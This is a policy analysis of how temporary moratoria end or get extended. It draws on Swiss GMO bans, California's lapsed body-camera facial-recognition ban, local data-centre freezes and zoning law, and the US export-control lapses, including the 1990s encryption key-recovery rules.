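| December 2021 | December 2025 | To decide how to regulate plants altered with newer techniques, such as genome editing |
| December 2025 | December 2030 | To finish a separate law on those techniques |

The first extension is the easiest to defend, because it gave researchers time to finish work already under way. The programme's 2012 report found no evidence that the modified plants on the market harmed health or the environment, and projected only small economic benefits for Swiss farmers. Supporters of the crops said the findings removed the safety case for a ban, while opponents said such small benefits did not justify giving up a reputation for natural food.

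The research had answered the question that the extension was meant to settle, but the ban continued because much of the disagreement was about whether the country should market its farming as free of genetic modification. That depends on what people value and what buyers will pay for, so more safety studies could not settle it. A drafter who justifies a moratorium by the need for evidence should ask the main opponents which findings would change their minds. If they can't name any, the moratorium should lead to something other than research, such as a vote.

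The government also drafted permanent rules during the moratorium, a step governments often skip. In 2016 it sent Parliament rules that would have required farmers to keep modified and ordinary crops apart and allowed regions to declare themselves free of modified crops. Parliament rejected those rules but kept the extension of the moratorium. Parliament later told the government to propose, by mid-2024, a way to approve plants made with newer techniques and containing no foreign genes. The government didn't put a draft law out for public consultation until spring 2025, which left too little time to pass it before the moratorium was due to end that December.

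In 2005 voters approved the ban for five years, but by the end of 2030 it will have lasted 25. The repeated extensions can be defended, since voters clearly chose the ban, farmers have shown little interest in ending it, and each extension gave Parliament a chance to change course. But they leave plant breeders and researchers unable to know whether there will ever be a domestic market, and they let lawmakers avoid deciding whether they support a permanent ban.

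A lapse would also have had less effect than either side sometimes implied, because the Swiss Gene Technology Act would still have required a permit for each modified crop. Switzerland would have lacked detailed rules for separating one farmer's modified maize from a neighbour's ordinary maize. Parliament had rejected those rules in 2017.

### California: a ban that expired with nothing in its place

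AB 1215, California's temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, let people go to court for an order enforcing it, but it did not require any agency to test the technology, collect data on errors or draft a rule to replace the ban. Its three-year term came from bargaining in the state Senate and was not set to fit any programme of work.

Senator Steven Bradford's SB 1038, which would have made the ban permanent, failed in 2022. Assemblymember Lori Wilson's AB 1034, which would have revived the lapsed ban, did not become law either. Police organisations opposed a renewed ban, arguing that facial recognition helps officers identify suspects and missing people.

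Phil Ting, the Assembly member who had written the original ban, tried regulation instead. His AB 642 of 2023 would have set minimum standards for police use of facial recognition. A narrower bill in 2024, AB 1814, would have stopped officers from treating a match as the only basis for an arrest or search. Neither passed. The American Civil Liberties Union's Californian branches opposed both bills because they thought weak rules would legitimise a technology that the state should prohibit. People who agreed that police use needed limits were therefore divided between a ban and regulation, and having neither suited those who wanted no new limits.

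No state law now specifically prevents an officer from running facial recognition on body-camera footage, live or afterwards. Bans in cities such as San Francisco still bind those cities' officers. Elsewhere, department policy and the constitutional limits on searches and arrests apply, but an officer does not generally need a warrant to compare a face recorded in public with a database of police photographs. People who believe police have misused the technology can still sue under general law, but they no longer have the simpler claim under AB 1215, which required only proof that an officer had used it.

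Body cameras with facial recognition may be uncommon even where the law allows them. Axon, the largest American supplier of body cameras, said in 2019 that it would not add facial recognition to them, after its ethics board advised against it. That decision filled some of the gap while it lasted, but legislatures had no control over it. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise faces. A Californian city without a ban could run a similar trial.

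### What separated the outcomes

Whether a moratorium leads to a permanent rule depends in large part on having a named drafter, a deadline early enough to leave time for legislating, and agreement on what kind of rule should follow.

| Case | Who had to draft the successor | Deadline before the end | Agreed end state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drives | Expert groups, for guidance only | None for a permanent rule | No | No moratorium |
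| New Zealand | The environment minister | January 2003 for proposals, March for a bill | Yes, among a large majority in Parliament | New law in force as the freeze ended |
| Switzerland | The government | Yes, for some terms | No | Five extensions |
| California | Nobody | None | No | Expired without a successor |

The Swiss case is the most useful for telling these features apart. Switzerland had a government able to draft a permanent rule, a completed research programme and, later, a deadline for a bill. It still extended the moratorium every time because Parliament did not want the replacement the government offered. A drafter and a deadline can prevent delay through neglect, but they do little when lawmakers disagree about what should follow the moratorium.

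It would be circular to treat the passage of a law as evidence that legislators agreed. In New Zealand, there was evidence of agreement before anyone drafted the bill. In 2001 the government accepted the general direction of the Royal Commission's report, which recommended controlled use. California's legislature had no comparable statement in 2019. With only four cases, other explanations are possible. New Zealand has a single chamber of Parliament and a cabinet that controls most legislation, so a government there can keep to a timetable more easily than a Californian legislator, whose bill must pass two chambers and reach the governor.

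Writing a clause cannot create agreement on a permanent rule, so supporters of a moratorium should check for agreement before the vote by each writing one sentence describing the law they want when it ends. In New Zealand, "The regulator may approve releases case by case and attach conditions" would have worked. If supporters write incompatible sentences, as advocates of a ban and advocates of regulation would have done in California, they should expect the moratorium to be extended or to lapse. If they still want it, they should choose its term and fallback law with that in mind.

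If the sentence does exist, the moratorium can put it to work through a few provisions:

1. State the intended successor in the law's purpose clause, so that a later legislature has to explain any departure from it.
2. Name one minister or agency to draft it, and list the other statutes that will need to change.
3. Set the deadline by counting back from the end date. New Zealand's government planned to introduce its bill about seven months before expiry and needed nearly all of that time. A legislature that sits for only part of the year needs more.
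4. Allow the research that the successor depends on, under permit if necessary.
5. Require any bill to extend the moratorium to report what the last term produced and what the next one is for.

The fifth provision would not have stopped the Swiss extensions, because Parliament could always give a reason. But it would have made it harder to ignore that the reason kept changing, from safety research to rules for neighbouring fields and then to genome editing. A town that pauses new data centres for six months has much less time, so it needs to choose its drafter and settle its intended rule before the pause begins.

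## Holding the position with interim local ordinances

American towns and counties control building mainly through zoning ordinances, which set out what landowners may build in each district. Many do not mention data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Writing a new rule takes months of drafting, notices and hearings. An interim ordinance stops officials from approving a land use during those months, so it is both a moratorium and a bridging measure.

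### The rush to file

Local governments adopt these freezes quickly because a developer who gets far enough under the old rules may gain vested rights, a legal entitlement to finish the project under those rules after they change. According to the law firm Vorys, some states grant certain rights once a developer submits a complete application and others once the authority issues a permit. Elsewhere a developer needs both an approval and substantial spending in good-faith reliance on it. Where filing is enough, public notice of a zoning change gives developers a chance to file before the change takes effect.

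Prince William County, Virginia, gave developers advance notice when it moved to end their automatic right to build data centres. The law firm Venable warned clients in *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026) that the time to preserve their rights would "close quickly", and offered to help before the change took effect.

Virginia's Supreme Court held in 1975 that counties had no power to freeze applications, according to the working paper *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026). Pennsylvania's highest court has also refused to infer such a power from general zoning law, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. Loudoun County, Virginia, the centre of the world's largest data-centre market, therefore changed its zoning without a freeze. In March 2025 it began requiring special approval for data centres in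 key industrial districts, but applications accepted before February stayed under the old rules.

A freeze can leave a dispute over which projects were filed in time to escape it. Chatham County, North Carolina, paused data centres in February 2026. Eco TIP (2026), the developer of an industrial park there, claims vested rights in its complaint against the county. It says it had spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the use was allowed.

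### California's section 65858, step by step

California has one of the more detailed statutes on interim ordinances. The text of Government Code section 65858 on FindLaw, current as of 1 January 2026, works as follows:

1. **The vote.** A city council or county board may adopt an interim ordinance without the usual zoning procedure, but only by a four-fifths vote. Two members of a five-member board can therefore block it. The banned use must be one that may conflict with a plan or zoning proposal that the local government is studying, or intends to study within a reasonable time.
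2. **The findings.** The ordinance must include findings that public health, safety or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat", and that approving more permits or other entitlements would cause it.
3. **The first term.** The freeze ends 45 days after adoption.
4. **The extensions.** After public notice and a hearing, the board may extend the freeze by 10 months and 15 days, and later by one more year. Each extension needs the same findings and another four-fifths vote, and there can be no more than two.
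5. **The report.** Ten days before each expiry, the board must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem.
6. **The bar on restarting.** Any later interim ordinance covering the same property ends when the first one does, including its extensions. The board may adopt a new one only in response to a different event or set of circumstances.

A board can instead give notice and hold a hearing before its first vote. It then needs only one extension, of 22 months and 15 days. Both routes allow two years in total, but under the second, applicants get notice before the freeze begins.

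Imperial County, in the desert near the Mexican border, provides real dates for a calendar. Its board voted unanimously on 16 June 2026 to freeze data-centre projects through July, as Suzuki (2026), in *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*, reported. If a county started on that date and used both extensions, its deadlines would be:

| Date | What has to happen |
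|---|---|
| 16 June 2026 | The board adopts the freeze |
| 21 July 2026 | The board issues its first report |
| 31 July 2026 | The 45 days end, so the board must already have held a hearing and voted for an extension |
| 5 June 2027 | The board issues its second report |
| 15 June 2027 | The first extension ends, so the board must already have voted for the second |
| 16 May 2028 | Last day to pass a permanent zoning ordinance that takes effect in time |
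| 5 June 2028 | The board issues its final report |
| 15 June 2028 | The freeze ends, with no further extension available |

The May date allows for the 30 days an ordinary county ordinance in California needs to take effect. The planning commission must consider the proposal first, so the county would need a full draft by early 2028.

The first deadline is the riskiest because of the bar on restarting. If the board missed a vote and let the freeze lapse on 31 July 2026, on a plain reading of the statute it could not adopt another for the same reasons, and it would lose the remaining 22 months.

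### Proving an immediate threat

Californian courts enforce the findings requirement. Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, froze new charter schools after receiving several inquiries about opening them. *Mere inquiries about potential land uses is insufficient* (2019) describes the appeal ruling that rejected those inquiries as a justification. The California Attorney General (2023) later cited the case to warn that an urgency ordinance without the required showing is invalid as a matter of law.

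The ruling makes it hard for a city to time an interim ordinance. The city may have too little evidence of a threat when a developer first shows interest, but by the time there is a firm proposal, the developer may have a stronger claim to build under the old rules. In a case about San Juan Capistrano, the California Court of Appeal's *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (1999) held that an interim ordinance may not prohibit the processing of development applications, so developers can keep preparing projects for approval during the freeze.

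Imperial County approved a data centre of nearly a million square feet, then changed its mind (Brennan, 2026, *This rural, California county approved a massive new data center*). The developer sued, arguing that community opposition was not an immediate threat. In September the court found that the county had not provided enough evidence of an immediate threat (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

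The ruling did not clear the way for the project. Suzuki (2026) reported in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* that a judge had overturned the county's approval earlier that month because officials had illegally shielded the development from state environmental review. Permanent environmental law therefore held up the project independently of the emergency freeze. A county considering an interim ordinance should check what its existing laws require, since they may give it more time than it expects.

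### How long the Constitution allows

The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay compensation when they take private property for public use. The leading case on whether a freeze counts as a taking is the Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency was writing a plan to protect Lake Tahoe, where building had increased the runoff that feeds algae and clouds the water. When it could not meet its deadlines, it imposed two consecutive moratoria, from August 1981 to April 1984, that stopped virtually all building on the most sensitive land for 32 months.

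Owners who had bought lots to build homes argued that a ban on all economic use always requires compensation, however short. The Court rejected this argument six to three. The majority reasoned that land regains its value when a temporary ban ends, so judges must consider the whole period of ownership. It also feared that automatic compensation would make officials rush their plans or abandon moratoria, which would encourage owners to build before a plan was ready.

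A 32-month freeze can still be unlawful after this decision. Courts still look at the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action. The Tahoe owners lost on those factors in the trial court and did not appeal that part of the ruling. The majority accepted that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", but declined to set a limit.

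In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist counted almost six years in which owners could not build, because a court order blocked the agency's 1984 plan until 1987. He argued that a government that took over land for a fixed period would have to pay for it, and that owners lose just as much when a regulation leaves their land idle. This is a strong argument about fairness to individual owners, but the majority answered that ordinary planning delays also leave land idle, and that requiring compensation for all of them would make planning very expensive.

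In California, the two-year statutory limit applies well before this constitutional question becomes pressing. Some local governments elsewhere have adopted much longer moratoria. In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (Jeffrey, 2026), the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, describes the town's five-year moratorium on AI data centres, which is almost twice as long as the Tahoe freeze. A developer could reasonably question whether a town needs five years to write a zoning rule.

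### The data-centre moratoria of 2025 and 2026

Published totals of these moratoria vary widely because researchers count different things. Bommarito identified 222 instruments in 30 states by April 2026, including some proposals that no council had yet adopted. About 207 mentioned data centres, and the rest dealt with related uses such as solar farms and battery storage. S&P Global cites a Bipartisan Policy Center count of 54 local data-centre moratoria that July. In August the National League of Cities listed 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, though the real number was probably higher, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). By October, KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) put the number of communities with a moratorium or ban at nearly 500.

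These figures can't be read as a trend, but Bommarito's dated entries show rapid growth. Local governments adopted 59 of the listed measures in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Ohio had 35 entries, Michigan 34, Georgia 24 and North Carolina 19. Most bans are in metropolitan areas, although more new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*).

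The median length in Bommarito's data is one year. Monterey Park, California, started with 45 days under section 65858, while Bloomington and Normal in Illinois chose six months and Huron County, Michigan, chose three years, according to News From The States. In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year statewide pause on environmental permits for data centres expected to draw more than 50 megawatts.

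### What residents, developers and officials want

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). Residents at local hearings complain mainly about water, electricity bills, noise and property values. Nearly 900 people attended a hearing in Monroe County, Georgia. Jeffrey writes that one large data centre can use as much water as all of Lochbuie.

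Data-centre developers care most about time. An interviewee in CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* said that a temporary pause "might as well be a ban" for an industry competing to open facilities quickly, which is why some developers sue over freezes that would end within a year. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for developers, told S&P Global that data centres will be built anyway and the task is to build them responsibly.

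Officials are divided. The National Association of Counties' *The "Backslash Backlash* (2026) describes county leaders weighing the tax revenue from data centres against frustrated, sometimes angry, crowds. Hester, a Maryland state legislator quoted by Spotlight PA (2026), said counties "need time" to update their zoning because no standards yet exist for local effects on water, air and noise. Cheyenne, Wyoming, decided against a one-year moratorium after a lengthy hearing. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if governments use it to gather data and make information public.

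### After the freeze

Coweta County, Georgia, faced a proposal worth about $17 billion on some 830 acres. It adopted a 180-day moratorium and replaced it with a permanent data-centre ordinance in December 2025. Troup County, also in Georgia, adopted a 90-day moratorium when it faced a $9.7 billion proposal. Bommarito found no replacement, so the moratorium appears to have expired, leaving the ordinary zoning rules in force.

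The shorter term may have contributed, but it is not the full explanation. Social Circle, a Georgia city, also began with a 90-day freeze, extended it once and had permanent permit requirements by January 2026. Mason, Michigan, needed less than five weeks of its 90 days to create a new zoning district. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days so that residents have a real chance to take part. That seems sensible for a county starting from nothing, but a government that already has a draft can finish sooner.

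A permanent rule may also be stricter than its supporters first proposed or developers feared. Groton, Connecticut, imposed a one-year moratorium on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet, then permanently banned those larger than 12,500. DeKalb County, Georgia, by contrast, began a 100-day moratorium in July 2025 and extended it twice, to June 2026, while it worked on a five-tier system for classifying data centres.

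Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, before it had time to write permanent rules. A developer had sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning powers. The commissioners replaced the moratorium with a development checklist, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees.

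Weak drafting makes such challenges easier. Among 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analysed, 59 percent did not define the use they banned and 77 percent contained no exemptions. Only 13.5 percent kept the moratorium from outlasting its purpose by ending it on a set date or when permanent rules took effect, whichever came first.

Bommarito advises local governments to start drafting the permanent rule by the midpoint of the freeze. Under a 45-day ordinance, the midpoint comes about three weeks after the vote, so drafting has to begin before the vote. The timetable also needs to leave time to correct mistakes. Jones County, Georgia, had to rescind its new data-centre zoning in November 2025 after discovering defects in the public notice, and planned to repeat the process.

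## Keeping controls in force after their statute lapses

When a temporary law lapses, a government can sometimes keep its rules in force under a different law. The United States did this for most of the years between 1994 and 2018 with its export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The statute behind the controls, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired repeatedly. Each time, the president declared a national emergency and continued the regulations under another statute.

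In December 1996, the government added a two-year rule on encryption to export regulations that were already running on emergency power. The rule let companies export stronger encryption if they committed to developing products that let officials read the encrypted contents. Exports stayed under control both when the statute lapsed and when the two years ran out, but the government did not get the products it wanted.

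### Why the act kept expiring

Congress created a peacetime system of export controls in 1949 and put an end date on every version of the law. In 1977 the administration asked for a permanent act. A House committee refused because it felt that "such important regulatory legislation should be periodically reviewed". The committee added that, after a lapse, the president could declare an emergency and continue the regulations under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress was then writing. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the committee's report in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003) and counted six lapses of the 1979 version of the law.

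| Act expired | Congress revived it | Length of the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | December 1983 | Seven weeks |
| March 1984 | July 1985 | Fifteen months |
| September 1990 | March 1993 | Two and a half years |
| June 1994 | July 1994 | Five days |
| August 1994 | November 2000 | Six years |
| August 2001 | Never; a new law followed in August 2018 | Seventeen years |

Most members of Congress wanted export controls of some kind but disagreed on the details. In 1984, House and Senate negotiators settled nearly all their differences, but they could not agree on how far the Defense Department could review exports to friendly countries or on a set of sanctions on South Africa (Harris and Bialos, 1985, *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls*).

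In 1999 a Senate committee approved a replacement act by 20 votes to 0, but the chairmen of four other committees kept it off the floor. The Senate passed a similar bill by 85 to 14 on 6 September 2001. According to *The Export Administration Act* (Fergusson, 2003), two House committees, one before the Senate vote and one after, amended the House version in ways that the Bush administration strongly opposed, and the bill went no further.

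The emergency power probably made this stalemate easier to tolerate. Exporters needed the same licences after each lapse as before, so Congress faced little pressure to act.

### How the emergency power worked

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president regulate or prohibit exports after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it by public notice. When the Export Administration Act was about to lapse in 2001, President George W. Bush signed an emergency order on 17 August, three days before the expiry, so the export regulations stayed in force without a break. President Obama continued that emergency again in August 2012, explaining that Congress had not renewed the Export Administration Act.

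President Clinton (1994), in *Message to the Congress on Continuation of Export Control Regulations*, argued during the five-day lapse that without continued controls, foreign parties would have "unrestricted access" to American commercial technology. That is a good reason to have export controls, but an odd basis for declaring an emergency, since Congress chose the expiry date and could have removed the threat with a one-line extension. Harris and Bialos seriously doubted that a lapse met the legal test for an emergency. They still thought the regulations valid, because Congress had planned for this use of emergency powers and courts rarely question a president's finding of an emergency.

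Courts have accepted the use of emergency powers to keep export controls in force after their statute lapses. In a case that arose from a lapse in the 1970s, defendants convicted of shipping laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without a licence challenged the president's use of an older emergency statute to keep the licensing rules in force. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld their convictions in 1982 because that statute gave the president broad power over exports. Other appeals courts later accepted the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as the authority for enforcing the regulations.

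### What the emergency power left out

The licensing rules carried over almost intact, but the penalties for breaking them did not. *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003) compares the maximum penalties under the two laws.

| Violation | Under the act | Under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Civil violation | $10,000, or $100,000 if it involved national security controls | $10,000 |
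| Wilful violation by an individual | $250,000 and ten years in prison | $50,000 and ten years in prison |
| Wilful violation by a company | $1 million or five times the value of the exports | $50,000 |

A company that deliberately made an illegal sale worth $10 million risked a fine of up to $50 million while the act was in force, and $50,000 when it had lapsed. Officials worried that companies would treat the lower fines as a cost of doing business. Congress did not fix this until 2007, when it raised the maximum civil penalty under IEEPA, the substitute law, to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

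Export enforcement agents also lost their power to make arrests, carry firearms and execute search warrants, because that power came from the act. To keep working as law enforcement officers, they had to become special deputy US marshals, which took money and time. The act had also authorised rules against American companies joining foreign boycotts of friendly countries. IEEPA does not mention boycotts, and some companies accused of breaking those rules argued that the department no longer had authority over them. American diplomats were urging Russia, China and others to strengthen their export control laws even though the US act had expired.

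The lapse also weakened the limits on the president. The act specified how the Commerce Department should run the controls, and IEEPA contains no such instructions. Harris and Bialos warned that a president could ignore the act's requirements during a lapse and redesign the system alone. Exporters had more room to sue, because the act had ruled out most judicial review and IEEPA did not, but Harris and Bialos expected few lawsuits to succeed.

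President Clinton used this freedom in his encryption order of November 1996. The act required officials to consider whether foreign companies already sold a comparable product, since a control achieves little if buyers can go elsewhere. Clinton declared those provisions inapplicable to encryption. The act allowed some exceptions, so he might have been able to do this while it was in force, but only by meeting its conditions. During the lapse, law-abiding exporters therefore had fewer protections, and violators faced lower fines.

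### Secrecy and appeals

A company that applies for an export licence tells the government what it is selling, to whom and for how much. Section 12(c) of the act required the department to keep that information confidential unless its release was in the national interest. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release records on request, but one of its exemptions covers records that a statute specifically protects. After a lapse, it was doubtful whether any statute still protected the licence information.

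Two Florida newspapers asked the Commerce Department for details of licences for exports to Cuba. In 2000 a federal district court ruled that the department could not use an executive order to keep the records secret, because an executive order is not a statute. That November, Congress moved the Export Administration Act's expiry date from August 1994 to August 2001, which Senator Phil Gramm said would protect data from the intervening years "as if there had been no interruption of authority". The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, then ruled for the department.

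The Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, had asked the department for applications to export to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The act had lapsed again by the time the D.C. Circuit decided the case in 2003, but the court still ruled for the department, with one judge dissenting. The majority reasoned that Congress had protected the data in such applications since 1949 and knew that presidents preserved the protection during every lapse. It read the act, IEEPA and the older emergency law together as showing that Congress wanted the data kept confidential.

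In 2012 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked the Department of Commerce to release applications to export surveillance equipment. The department replied that it had processed 45 since 2006, approved 24 and denied none, but it would not release them. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Commerce* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the department. The judge held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has no provision on withholding documents and that a president cannot extend a law that Congress has allowed to expire. The judge distinguished the earlier cases because Congress had revived the Export Administration Act while they were pending.

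The California ruling fits the exemption's wording better, because the only statute with a secrecy provision had expired. The D.C. Circuit had good evidence of what Congress wanted, but Congress could have made section 12(c) permanent at any time without settling its disputes over the rest of the act.

Congress did part of this in December 2014, when a law about transferring naval ships to other countries declared that section 12(c) "has been in effect from August 20, 2001". Koppel (2015), a Justice Department lawyer, told the Ninth Circuit that this plainly covered EFF's request, while EFF denied that Congress had meant the law to be retroactive. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2015), the Ninth Circuit set aside the 2013 ruling and sent the case back without deciding the point.

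The repair was also temporary and would expire after four years, in December 2018. Congress passed a permanent statute, the Export Control Reform Act, that August. The department now has a secrecy provision that does not expire, but it must still show that the provision covers the records in question. WorldECR (2025) reports that a judge found the department had not shown this for files about its listing of a Chinese chipmaker.

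An emergency order could not preserve a right of appeal either. In 2009 the Commerce Department fined Micei International, a Macedonian supplier of sporting goods and military equipment, $126,000 over transactions in 2003 and suspended its export privileges for five years. The department told the company to appeal directly to the D.C. Circuit, as the lapsed act had provided. The court held in *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010) that this right of appeal had expired with the act, because only Congress can give a federal court the power to hear a case and nothing in IEEPA let the president do so.

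Micei filed its appeal in the court where the department told it to, and more than a year later that court sent the case to a district court. The dispute ended in a settlement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Micei International Order* required the company to set up an export compliance programme.

### Choosing a substitute

Courts let presidents go on restricting exports because IEEPA expressly gives them that power. The orders ran into trouble when they had to do something that IEEPA does not mention, such as keeping records secret or sending appeals to a particular court. A drafter who hopes that an older power will cover a lapse should therefore check the older statute's text for each function of the temporary one. Some functions are safer in a permanent law from the start:

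- penalties, if the older law's are too low to deter anyone;
- powers of search and arrest;
- confidentiality for information that people must hand over;
- rights of appeal, including which court hears them.

Congress could have made the act's enforcement provisions permanent and let only the power to impose controls expire. That would have kept the regular review that the House committee wanted in 1977, at much less risk to enforcement. But it might have made Congress even slower to renew the act.

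The substitute authority also needs limits. Harris and Bialos proposed amending IEEPA so that a president who used it during a lapse would have to keep the regulations without material change. This would have stopped presidents from using a lapse to rewrite the system, but the lapse lasted 17 years, which is a long time to leave technology rules without material change.

By 2001 both parties in the Senate wanted to stop relying on IEEPA to keep export controls in force. The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs called it "a poor instrument for maintaining export controls indefinitely" in *The Export Administration Act of 2001* (2001). The committee's bill would have expired in September 2004 unless the president reported to Congress on how the controls were working and either proposed reforms or certified that none were necessary. This would have forced a review without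 requiring a new vote. The act that Congress passed in 2018, which later served as the legal basis for export controls on AI models, has no expiry date.

### Encryption moves to the emergency regulations

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Key length is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. An attacker with no better method has to try the keys one by one, so key length was a convenient measure of strength for regulators.

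The US government had long classed nearly all encryption as a munition. The State Department controlled its export under the Arms Export Control Act, which did not lapse, and generally allowed commercial products with 40-bit keys. Software companies complained that foreign customers wanted stronger protection and could buy it from competitors. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies feared that strong encryption would hide the communications of terrorists, criminals and hostile governments.

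The Clinton administration proposed key recovery. An approved third party, or sometimes the company itself, would hold a spare key that officials with legal authority could use to read the data without the user's knowledge. In November 1996 the president moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. This shifted it from a statute still in force to regulations whose statute had expired two years earlier.

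The terms are in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), an interim rule that took effect on 30 December 1996. The bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that ran the controls, skipped the usual consultation on the ground that the rule concerned military and foreign affairs. The rule treated three groups of products differently:

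- **Up to 40 bits.** Mass-market software could qualify for a review of about a week, after which exporters could treat it much like other software.
- **Up to 56 bits without key recovery.** Companies could export these products until 31 December 1998 if they committed to key recovery.
- **Any length with key recovery.** Companies could export these after a one-time review, with no end date.

Sales to seven countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, were outside both of the last two arrangements.

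### The two-year window

The middle group was the temporary part. To qualify, a manufacturer had to submit its product for review with a business plan for developing and marketing key-recovery products during the two years. The bureau estimated that a plan would take 40 hours to prepare. Permission lasted six months at a time, and each renewal depended on the company meeting the benchmarks in its plan. A distributor's permission to sell a product ended on the same day as the manufacturer's.

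The six-monthly renewals let the bureau respond before the end date if a company did nothing. But the bureau was to judge plans on "good faith efforts", such as spending on research and how soon the company would name someone to hold the keys. A company could meet that standard without selling any key-recovery products.

The rule also covered customers still using a 56-bit product after the window closed. Exporters could maintain and repair those products during and after the two years, and supply upgrades that did not strengthen the encryption. With a licence, they could also sell existing customers additional copies in proportion to the number they already had. A bank that bought a system in 1997 therefore knew it could still get it fixed in 2000. Without that assurance, foreign buyers would have had good reason to avoid a product whose supplier might lose its export permission within two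 years.

Exporters with State Department licences could likewise ship whatever quantity those licences still allowed. Anyone with an application still pending at the State Department had to refile it with the Commerce Department.

### A successor on the last day

Vice President Al Gore announced a new policy on 16 September 1998, but the government did not publish the further interim rule implementing it until 31 December, the last day of the window (Federal Register, 1998). The rule took effect the same day, so companies could keep exporting 56-bit products without a break.

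The new rule dropped the old one's conditions, so companies no longer had to file key-recovery plans, undergo six-monthly reviews or name a key holder. After a technical review, they could export most 56-bit products anywhere except the seven excluded countries. Products that the bureau had already approved under a plan qualified automatically. The rule also allowed encryption of any key length for overseas subsidiaries of American companies and, in listed countries, for insurers, medical users and online shops. The special rights for existing customers became largely unnecessary, because companies could now sell 56-bit products to new customers too.

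The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the controls were relaxed further within two years. The January 2000 rules let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government users after a technical review, and retail products to governments as well. The same seven countries remained excluded, and companies had to report some exports of products above 64 bits. The October 2000 rules removed the distinction between government and private buyers in 23 countries, including the members of the European Union, and generally ended a 30-day wait before exporting.

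Court challenges added to the pressure. Several plaintiffs argued that software source code is a form of speech, so requiring a licence to publish it online was censorship in advance. The 1996 rule was awkward to defend against this argument because it restricted source code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit struck down the encryption regulations on free-speech grounds. It later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the January 2000 rules came out before the rehearing.

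Congress did not revive the Export Administration Act until 13 November 2000, so the government wrote every encryption rule in this sequence, from the first key-recovery bargain to its abandonment, during the lapse.

### Why unbroken controls did not produce key recovery

The policy failed because of the bargain itself and because other options were available in the market, not because of the emergency regime's legal weaknesses. Higher fines would have mattered to companies that broke the rules, but the companies that took the bargain were following them.

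Companies got permission to export 56-bit products first and had to deliver key recovery later. If few delivered, the government's only sanction was to let the permission expire on 31 December 1998. That would have sent 56-bit products back to case-by-case licensing and hurt American companies, which the policy was also meant to help. The assurances to existing customers further weakened the threat, and companies could reasonably guess that the government would not carry it out.

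Customers outside the United States also had little reason to want a product that American officials could read. The Commerce Department's account of its controls, *Encryption*, cites a survey that found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries in 1997, alongside 963 American ones. The department argued that American products were generally better and that foreign competition did not seriously threaten them. But it conceded that few if any customers checked encryption quality before buying. They chose by price, features and advertised strength, and some foreign producers used the American controls in their marketing. If customers did not check quality, better American cryptography would not have made up for key recovery.

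The 56-bit limit also became outdated. In July 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It would have found a 40-bit key in seconds. By the time the window closed, the 56-bit encryption that companies had accepted conditions to export was no longer strong. In October 2000 the government's standards agency chose the method for a new encryption standard with keys of 128 to 256 bits.

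The government kept some of what it wanted. Most exporters still had to submit their products for a technical review, which told officials what was on the market. The department also reported that industry was promoting "recoverable" products, which gave access to the data without anyone holding a spare key, and had agreed to help law enforcement understand new technology. In fiscal year 1998 it approved 1,575 of 1,753 encryption licence applications and denied 13, although those figures leave out companies that expected a refusal and never applied.

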